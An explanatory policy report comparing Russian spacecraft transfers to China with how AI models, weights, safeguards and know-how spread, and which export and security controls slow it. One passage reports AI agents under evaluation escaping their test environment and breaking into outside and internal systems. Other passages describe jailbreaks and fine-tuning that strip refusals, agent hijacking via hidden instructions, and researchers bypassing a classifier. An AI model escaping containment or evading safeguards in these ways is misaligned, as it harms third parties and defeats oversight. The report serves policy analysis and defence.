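| 3-fold | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | 4,800 | 800 |
| 16-fold | 1,800 | 110 |
| 60-fold | 480 | 8 |

The bottom row is hard to believe over two years, and a rate that held for a few models in one period may not continue. But at the sixfold rate, a follower with 5,000 chips could match the model after one year if it also learned the more efficient methods, through the routes above or its own research.

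Besides final training runs, developers have to pay for chips to test ideas, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Agents add to the cost at OpenAI, where the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company trying to lead has to pay for its own failed experiments, but followers can save some of this money by skipping experiments that others have already published.

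Anthropic argues that Chinese companies need advanced chips to distil at scale, and Reuters also found that distillation cannot eliminate the need for computing power. Yet Luong describes Chinese developers working close to the frontier despite significant limits on their computing. Limited computing power therefore seems to be the main barrier to taking the lead, but a much weaker barrier for a developer content to stay several months behind.

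## Do safety measures travel with the technology?

Safety equipment passed from Russia to China fairly reliably, because China planned to fly its own crews. But China had to develop and pay for safe operating practices itself, such as keeping a spare spacecraft ready. AI safeguards transfer less reliably. Refusals trained into a model are copied with its weights, but the recipient can train them away. The filters and account checks that a provider runs stay on its servers. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable safeguard after release, though the main evidence covers one kind of knowledge in small models.

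### Safety equipment on a spacecraft

The Soviet Union learned the value of pressure suits from an accident. In June 1971, as Soyuz 11 prepared to re-enter the atmosphere, the separation of its modules jolted open a valve that should have stayed shut until the capsule was near the ground. The cabin lost its air and all three cosmonauts died. They had no pressure suits because the cabin was too small for three people wearing them. Soviet designers then introduced the Sokol suit and removed a seat to make room, and Soyuz did not carry three people again until 1980.

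China learned this lesson without losing a crew or giving up a seat. Anyone could learn from public accounts that a crew needs suits, and China's engineers learned how to make them by copying the Sokol suit that China bought.

A crewed spacecraft needs breathable air and a survivable landing, so no buyer would leave out life support or the landing system. Spacesuits and escape systems matter only when something else fails, and a state can fly without them, as the Soviet Union did in 1964 when Voskhod 1 carried three men with neither. China included both. The death of a crew would have been a disaster for the programme and for the leaders who had approved it.

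### Keeping a spare ship ready

On 5 November 2025 the crew of Shenzhou 20 noticed a small triangular mark on the edge of a window in their capsule. City News Service's *How China Responded to Shenzhou-20's Window Crack* (2025) says this was the day before their planned return, while the German broadcaster DW gives 5 November as the return date. The mark was a crack, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that a micrometeoroid probably caused it.

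China's space station normally supports three people, and it now had six. After nine extra days, the Shenzhou 20 crew flew home in Shenzhou 21, the ship that had brought their replacements. NASASpaceflight's *Shenzhou 22 launches uncrewed to Chinese Tiangong space station* (2025) attributes the choice to the station's supplies. China in Space's *Replacement Shenzhou-22 Spacecraft to Launch in a Week* explains that the three people still on board had only the cracked ship for an emergency. This lasted eleven days, until an uncrewed Shenzhou 22 launched on 25 November and docked about three and a half hours later.

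China managed this within three weeks because it already had a ship and a rocket in preparation. Shenzhou 22 was due to fly in spring 2026, but the programme keeps the next craft available for an early launch. SpaceNews' *China faces temporary emergency launch gap after space station lifeboat crisis* describes the rule as "one launch, one on standby" and reports that workers cut the usual launch campaign from about 30 days to 16. The rescue used up the standby ship, so the programme could not have mounted another rescue as quickly until Shenzhou 23 was ready. It hurried to finish that ship two months early.

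None of the known purchases from Russia included this practice. Chinese planners could watch Russia do something similar in early 2023, when it sent an empty Soyuz to the International Space Station to replace one that had lost its coolant. The idea is easy to copy, but China has to keep paying for a spacecraft and a rocket that it may not need for months. An AI provider's nearest equivalent is a team that watches for misuse and can respond within hours, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one.

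### Which AI safeguards survive a transfer?

Developers can add safeguards to a model at three stages. Before training, they can filter the data so that the model never learns, for example, how to make a virus more infectious. In post-training, they can teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, they can run classifiers (usually smaller models that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse), monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and check who their customers are. Only the first two kinds of safeguard are in the weights.

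| Route | Refusals trained into the weights | Dangerous material left out of training data | Classifiers and account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Arrive, but the recipient can remove them | Arrives, and is harder to undo | Do not arrive |
| Licensed hosting | Stay in place unless the host may retrain the model | Stays in place | Depend on whoever operates the model |
| Theft of readable weights | Arrive, but the thief can remove them | Arrives, and is harder to undo | Do not arrive |
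| Distillation | Mostly lost | Depends on the new model's own training data | Do not arrive, but can interrupt the collection of answers |

Open release and theft have the same effect on safeguards, because both give the recipient readable weights, and the recipient can then fine-tune the refusals away. The recipient also runs the model on its own machines, so the developer's classifiers do nothing unless the recipient installs them. A thief might steal the classifiers too, but would have little reason to use them.

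Licensed hosting preserves most safeguards if the developer still runs the model. Google operates the Gemini models that it installs in customers' buildings, so it can run filters there. On an air-gapped machine, however, it presumably can't compare one customer's requests with other customers' requests, which is how a provider can spot misuse spread across many accounts. A partner that runs the model itself, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models, has to do its own monitoring.

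Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models distilled without permission were unlikely to keep its safeguards. The company had a commercial interest in this argument, but the way distillation works supports it. A developer that distils Claude by training its own model on thousands of Claude's coding solutions collects no examples of Claude refusing to help with poisons, and it would probably discard any refusals it did get as failed answers.

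In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model with a particular preference, such as a favourite animal, and the students acquired the preference too. A teacher's caution might also pass to a student through unrelated data. But the effect disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models, as would normally be the case for a Chinese model trained on an American model's outputs.

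The release of Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 shows that some safeguards are lost when a developer releases a model's weights. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training was part of the weights released two weeks later. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people changed the model after that.

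Anthropic can restrict access to its strongest hacking model for as long as it keeps the weights to itself. Baptista and Chen report that this model, Mythos, is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. But anyone who stole Mythos would not need to remove any cybersecurity safeguards before using it.

### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

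The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested how much protection against misuse comes with the weights of Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, ran it on their own servers and tried to misuse it using only prompts.

They first sent 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. They then repeated the requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, and reported results for the most effective of 30 public ones. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a web browser component without any openly malicious framing. Each task allowed up to 300 turns. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive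 biological questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a bare model, but it tested the American models with their providers' classifiers switched on. It did not test Z.AI's own service, which may block more. The results therefore indicate little about whether Z.AI trains refusals less well than American companies do, but they are a good guide to what a recipient gets, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the bare model. They also understate what a determined recipient could get the model to do, because CAISI did not remove the trained refusals.

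Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3 two months later. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and designed the tests, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the gap between the models is plausible, because GLM-5.2 built attacks for CAISI without any jailbreak.

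A weak model can be fairly safe even with weak safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks, but that it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the strongest closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

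That kind of protection is running out. UK AISI estimated in July that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Defenders can use the same abilities to secure their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues point out, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders haven't fixed yet.

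### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for a safeguard that would still work after outsiders had a model's weights. They tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material, rather than teaching it to refuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with ordinary data and others with data from which they had filtered text related to biological weapons.

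The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, checked the rest and rejected those that looked dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

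The researchers tested the models with published questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice scores can mislead. A program that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on this test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that never presented the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

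The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. Safeguards added after the original training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also undid the added safeguards, but not the filtering. This matters in practice because a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work could remove an added safeguard by accident.

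Even so, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A state laboratory could do far more training, so the experiment shows that filtering makes misuse harder, not impossible. Filtering also did little when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the topic, helped in that case, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model, and a larger one might infer more from the data the filter left in.

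Filtering works best for knowledge that few customers need. Hacking knowledge would be much harder to filter out, because finding a software flaw takes much the same understanding as fixing it, and developers want their models to be good at programming.

Distillation can even strengthen this kind of protection when the developer wants it to. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and others, on models of up to 500 million parameters, in which distillation with filtered data made a suppressed ability harder to recover. But a company that copies a rival's model to save money has no particular reason to do this.

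The recipient of a filtered model has to supply what is missing, as China had to with the stripped Soyuz capsule. That would be a bigger obstacle to a small group than to a government with its own biologists.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Safety measures can also travel because somebody decides to share them. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. The Kennedy administration ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. The United States would be safer if no Soviet officer could fire a weapon without orders, and knowing about the locks would not make Soviet warheads more powerful.

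Later administrations were more reluctant to share the locks themselves. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, but had decided against giving it the locks. Sharing them faced legal obstacles, and some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from them. Pakistan suspected that American parts might contain a hidden switch to disable its warheads. The Clinton administration had also refused to give China the locks in the early 1990s, at about the time China could buy a Russian cabin suit, because it feared revealing too much.

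The idea of a lock was therefore easier to share than a working lock, which has to fit inside a warhead and can reveal something about the warhead's design. Some AI safety work raises the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess four areas of safety research for the risks of working with a rival, such as that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information. They find that verification (ways to check what another party is doing with its AI) and shared protocols for working safely may be suitable areas for cooperation.

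They are more wary of tests for whether a model can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because such tests involve sensitive national-security information that could leak. Questions good enough to identify a dangerous model also reveal some of what a weapon-maker needs to know.

Critics of sharing have good historical grounds for objecting that safety methods can also make better products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of which behaviour was better, presenting it partly as a way to make AI do what people want. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to GPT-3 and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year. A rival that had received this method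 privately would have gained a major commercial advantage along with a safety technique.

But few safety methods overlap with product development this much. Training on human judgements affects nearly everything a model does, whereas filtering out bioweapons material removes one ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering left other scores unchanged in their experiments, so a rival that adopted it would gain little except safety. They also released their code and models publicly. A rival would learn even less about training from a common format for reporting accidents or a rule about who must approve a release.

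Research that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably is harder to judge, because it could prevent accidents but also make the agents more useful to an army. The disadvantage of sharing such research depends on how soon the rival would have found the method anyway. AI developers are often only months apart, so the disadvantage may be small, but a few months' lead is also what the leading companies are trying hardest to protect.

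### Who is harmed when safeguards are missing?

A missing AI safeguard, unlike a missing spacesuit, can hurt outsiders, even when the developer tries to be careful. In the weeks before GLM-5.3's release, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

However, developers and governments have their own reasons to want safe AI. Z.AI gave up two weeks of its lead over other open models by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has tested domestic models since 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports CAICT's finding that attacks tripled one Chinese reasoning model's rate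 of harmful output. It also describes a flaw that would put off paying customers. Researchers at Peking University found that an ordinary-looking phrase about paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 into reasoning that never ended.

These motives favour safeguards that protect the model's own user, and the tests of Chinese models fit this pattern. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that somebody else's AI agent will carry them out. The victim is the agent's user, so a developer that ignores the problem will lose customers. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). By July 2026 Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, though it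 was still easier to hijack than the American models when CAISI designed attacks specifically for it. But GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack on a browser component, where the likely victims would be other people.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because it involves models from two companies nearly a year apart. Unlike resisting hijackers, refusing to build attacks also makes a model less useful to security staff, who build such attacks to test their own systems. And a developer that wants a reliable model may not be able to make one. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is bad for its users as well as everyone else.

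A government also has reason to worry about some harms to outsiders, since an engineered virus could spread to its own people and criminals can use an open-weight model against its companies. But it may want an unrestricted model for its intelligence services while insisting on safeguards for the public. Anthropic already keeps two versions of one model and reserves the less restricted one for vetted organisations. A government with readable weights could do the same and decide for itself who may use the less restricted version.

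## What controls apply to weights and know-how, and what does each slow down?

As of December 2026, American law restricts the chips that train AI models much more than the models themselves. The US government has dropped its only standing export rule written for model weights, so the protection of closed weights depends mainly on the security of the companies that hold them. Know-how has less protection, because trade-secret law punishes people who copy files but lets engineers take their experience to a new employer. The controls slow theft, bulk distillation and very large training runs, but they cannot recall weights that a developer has already published.

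| Control | Who enforces it | What it slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security around closed weights | The developer | Theft by criminals and most insiders | Determined attacks by states |
| US export law on models | US Commerce Department | Sending unpublished weights to restricted organisations | Published weights and most hosted access |
| US controls on chips and remote computing | US Commerce Department | Frontier-scale training by Chinese companies | Smaller runs, Chinese-made chips and smuggling |
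| Chinese limits on technology exports and travel | Chinese ministries and local authorities | Foreign takeovers and hiring | Weights and papers that Chinese companies publish |
| Trade-secret law | Courts, prosecutors and the companies that sue | Copying of confidential files | Experience, and thieves abroad |
| Measures against distillation | Model providers | Large campaigns through false accounts | Small campaigns and answers bought from other users |
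| Staged access | The developer, and once the Commerce Department | Misuse of the strongest released models | Open models of similar ability |

### Security around the weights

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers who attack whatever is easiest. Level 3 stops cybercrime groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 stops even their highest-priority operations. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack.

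Companies rarely disclose which level they meet, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, offered a personal estimate. Anthropic partly disclosed its target in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That is roughly level 3. For models with particular dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels based on RAND's. These are the companies' own targets, and outsiders have little means of checking them.

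One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. If the company capped outgoing traffic at, for example, 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, during which someone might notice it. The cap would not protect a training method short enough to fit in an email.

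No company is known to meet level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of detailed requirements for data centres at that level. A company at level 3 is still exposed to the states that would most want its weights.

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading company's best closed weights, though a state that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet. In the known leaks, somebody with permission to hold the weights passed them on. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company gave it to researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

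OpenAI had a different kind of breach in July 2026, when its own models compromised parts of its internal research systems as well as those of Hugging Face during a security test, according to the company's account, linked in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026). RAND's levels assume human attackers, but capable agents could let a modest criminal group attack like a much stronger one.

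RAND has since applied the five-level scale to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. A company can keep weights in a few guarded places, but insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND considers insights "far harder to contain".

### Export law on models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Among other things, it would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted models whose weights were public. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department formally removed most of it on 19 November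 2026, including the export category for model weights.

The rule might not have covered much anyway. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would have fallen below its threshold, and any fixed threshold covers less each year as training becomes more efficient.

Nothing equivalent has replaced it. A company still needs a licence to send unpublished weights to an organisation on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations, which has included Z.AI since January 2025. But American export law generally doesn't apply to freely available information, such as research papers, open-source code and published weights. An American company can therefore publish a model for Z.AI to download, even if it would need a licence to send Z.AI the same model privately.

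Congress could try to close this gap, but a new law might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In 1990s disputes over encryption, some American judges treated source code as protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights also count as speech, and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system in case they do. Weights are a harder case than source code because nobody can read them as an expression of ideas.

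The Commerce Department can also restrict a single model by letter. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign users in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

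Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, asks whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since the weights stay on the provider's servers. The department had earlier treated renting out remote computers as a service, not an export of the software on them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. If the broader reading stands, the government could cut foreigners off from any hosted American model, but not from a model whose weights are already public.

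### Chips and rented computing

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed which chips it allows. In December 2025, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in a third country and use them over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, narrows that route. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The requirement applies to the chips, so the government doesn't have to argue that renting them out is an export. Data centres that already serve such companies have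 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, but it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

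The rule therefore seriously hinders frontier training on rented chips, but it hinders catching up less. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then two years later a renter who kept up with new methods could match that model in a little over 100 days with the same 760 chips. A company could also run many smaller experiments without reaching the threshold.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A Chinese company could apparently stay under it by renting from unconnected data centres, though this would suit separate experiments better than a single large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly. It could also hide its identity by going through a reseller, as Chinese developers did to reach Claude. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but the licence requirement depends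 on what the exporter knows, so it works only if the investigation succeeds. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so a data centre may have to find out what its customer is running.

### China's limits on its own technology and staff

China also restricts exports of AI technology. In 2020 it added several kinds to its list of technologies that need an export licence, including systems that recommend content based on users' data. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese law on technology exports.

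Other limits are informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. These measures target the hiring and personal contact through which tacit knowledge spreads, but there is no public count of the people they have kept in China.

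Most leading Chinese developers still publish their weights. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), written jointly with another committee, calls this a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish, such as attracting developers who would otherwise choose a better-known American model. China mostly allows its weights to be released but tries to keep its companies and staff, while the United States puts most of its effort into controlling chips.

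### Trade secrets and publication

Trade-secret law allows prosecutors to charge people who steal AI secrets, and Linwei Ding is one of the few who have been criminally convicted. Ding worked at Google while setting up an AI company in China. Prosecutors said that Ding copied text from confidential files into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

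The uploads began in May 2022, almost four years before the verdict. Like the Russian trials of Danilov and Reshetin, the case came too late to recover the information, though it may deter others. The evidence against Ding was also stronger, because uploading files leaves a record. There would be no such record if an engineer remembered which training method worked and used it at a new company.

The law gives that engineer considerable protection. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Under federal trade-secret law, a court can't stop someone taking a new job merely because of what that person knows. These rules help American companies hire from one another and probably help the industry as a whole.

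Companies can slow the spread of know-how more easily by not publishing it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's June 2026 models as undisclosed. It also reports that Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about building cutting-edge AI. These classifiers address a newer route, in which a customer asks a strong model how to train another one, but they can't stop someone from asking an open model instead.

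### Measures against distillation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit building competing models, but they are hard to enforce against someone who opened an account under a false name in another country, so providers rely on detecting and closing such accounts.

Price doesn't stop distillers either. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000, which is trivial for a company training a frontier model.

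With Fable 5, Anthropic also began using an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer requests that a classifier flags as part of a distillation attempt. The company keeps all traffic for 30 days, which helps it find campaigns spread over many requests. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes another measure, from October 2026, that stops users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

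These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but a provider can't tell a customer's purpose from a single question. A distiller can also avoid contacting the provider by buying saved conversations from other users. Martindale (2026) says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this route is much harder to stop than direct collection. The House committees add that American firms are helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

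Existing law has gaps as well. *美国加速立法应对“对抗性蒸馏”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, points out that American prosecutors can seldom reach suspects overseas and would struggle to prove under trade-secret law that particular answers gave a rival model its abilities. A White House memorandum has declared foreign distillation campaigns a national-security threat, but that doesn't solve either problem.

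Congress is considering two bills. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that distil American models without permission. The House of Representatives had passed it by July, according to the Huxiu commentary, and Hansen was still calling on the government to enact it in mid-November. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Zhou found that as of October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation.

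Z.AI's case suggests that a listing would have a limited effect. The company had been listed for nineteen months, for helping China's military modernise, when it released GLM-5.3, a strong hacking model. The listing may have slowed Z.AI by making good chips harder to get, but it didn't stop the company from reading published research or, if the US agencies are right, from distilling American models.

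### Staged access to Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's handling of its strongest hacking models combined several of these controls. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

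Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Its classifiers send requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards, went only to the vetted partners. The government's order shut off both versions three days later.

Anthropic gives the general public less access than it gives its partners, and it has since divided security teams into three tiers of access. In some ways this resembles how Zvezda and Energia sold China individual items and withheld the rest.

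But Anthropic can cut off access to a model after selling it. It switched off two models for all their users on the evening it received the government's letter, whereas Zvezda couldn't take the Sokol suit back once Chinese engineers had it. Anthropic can also watch how customers use a model and fix weaknesses in its safeguards. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

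Withdrawing access can't recover what customers have already learned. A partner keeps the list of flaws that Mythos found in its software, and a distiller keeps every answer it collected. Staged access works best against people who need the model continuously, such as criminals who want help with each new attack.

It also works only while nothing similar is available elsewhere. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the flaws described in the Amazon report. All the models it tested could also write the one working attack in the report. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back, but it named the models and other people could repeat the test. If the result is right, the 18-day suspension kept very little from attackers, because they could have used other models for the same tasks.

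The April restriction probably achieved more. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 still fell short of the best closed models. Defenders therefore had several months to find and fix flaws before attackers could download a model nearly as strong. How much this helped depends on how many of those 10,000 flaws software owners fixed in time.

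Unlike Russia's refusals, the suspension also hurt the seller's own country, because American companies lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again about two weeks later, before it lifted the order. Anthropic then promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, so future disputes may happen before a release, when nobody yet depends on the model.

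### The case for spreading models widely

Governments have commercial reasons to want their companies' models used abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme promoting exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to models and applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this aim when it announced new limits on remote computing in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), committing the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Foreign customers who build their businesses on American models also give American companies income for research and some influence over technical standards.

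If American companies don't supply cheap, adaptable models, Chinese companies will. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and their first group of recommendations is to build one. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, September 2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

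Open release also allows more outside scrutiny. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because anyone can download the model. When METR studied Anthropic, by contrast, the company decided which evidence METR could publish. The experiments on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data also required researchers to retrain models freely, which hosted services usually don't allow. Companies can give researchers deeper access to closed models, but the companies choose which researchers get it.

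A customer with its own copy of a model also doesn't have to worry about a provider's prices, bankruptcy or disputes with its government. The June suspension would not have affected a hospital or ministry that used a downloaded model.

The security case starts from the same independence, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model if its developer later finds a dangerous ability in it. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called in July for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a longer lead. Hansen makes a non-commercial argument for one, that it would give American developers more time to make their models safe. This argument holds only if they use the time for safety instead of building stronger models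 sooner.

In a July 2024 review of open weights, a US Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. Models have become much more capable since then, but it still makes sense to compare the risk of publishing a model with the risk from closed models and other technology that people can already use, as the review did.

By that test, an American open model no stronger than GLM-5.3 would add little danger and bring most of the benefits of wide use. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026, which was well ahead of every open model in an ability that could hurt outsiders. But that lead lasted only months, so a permanent export ban would soon protect nothing. A temporary restriction with a review date fits the evidence better.

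### Do controls delay rivals or make them build their own supply?

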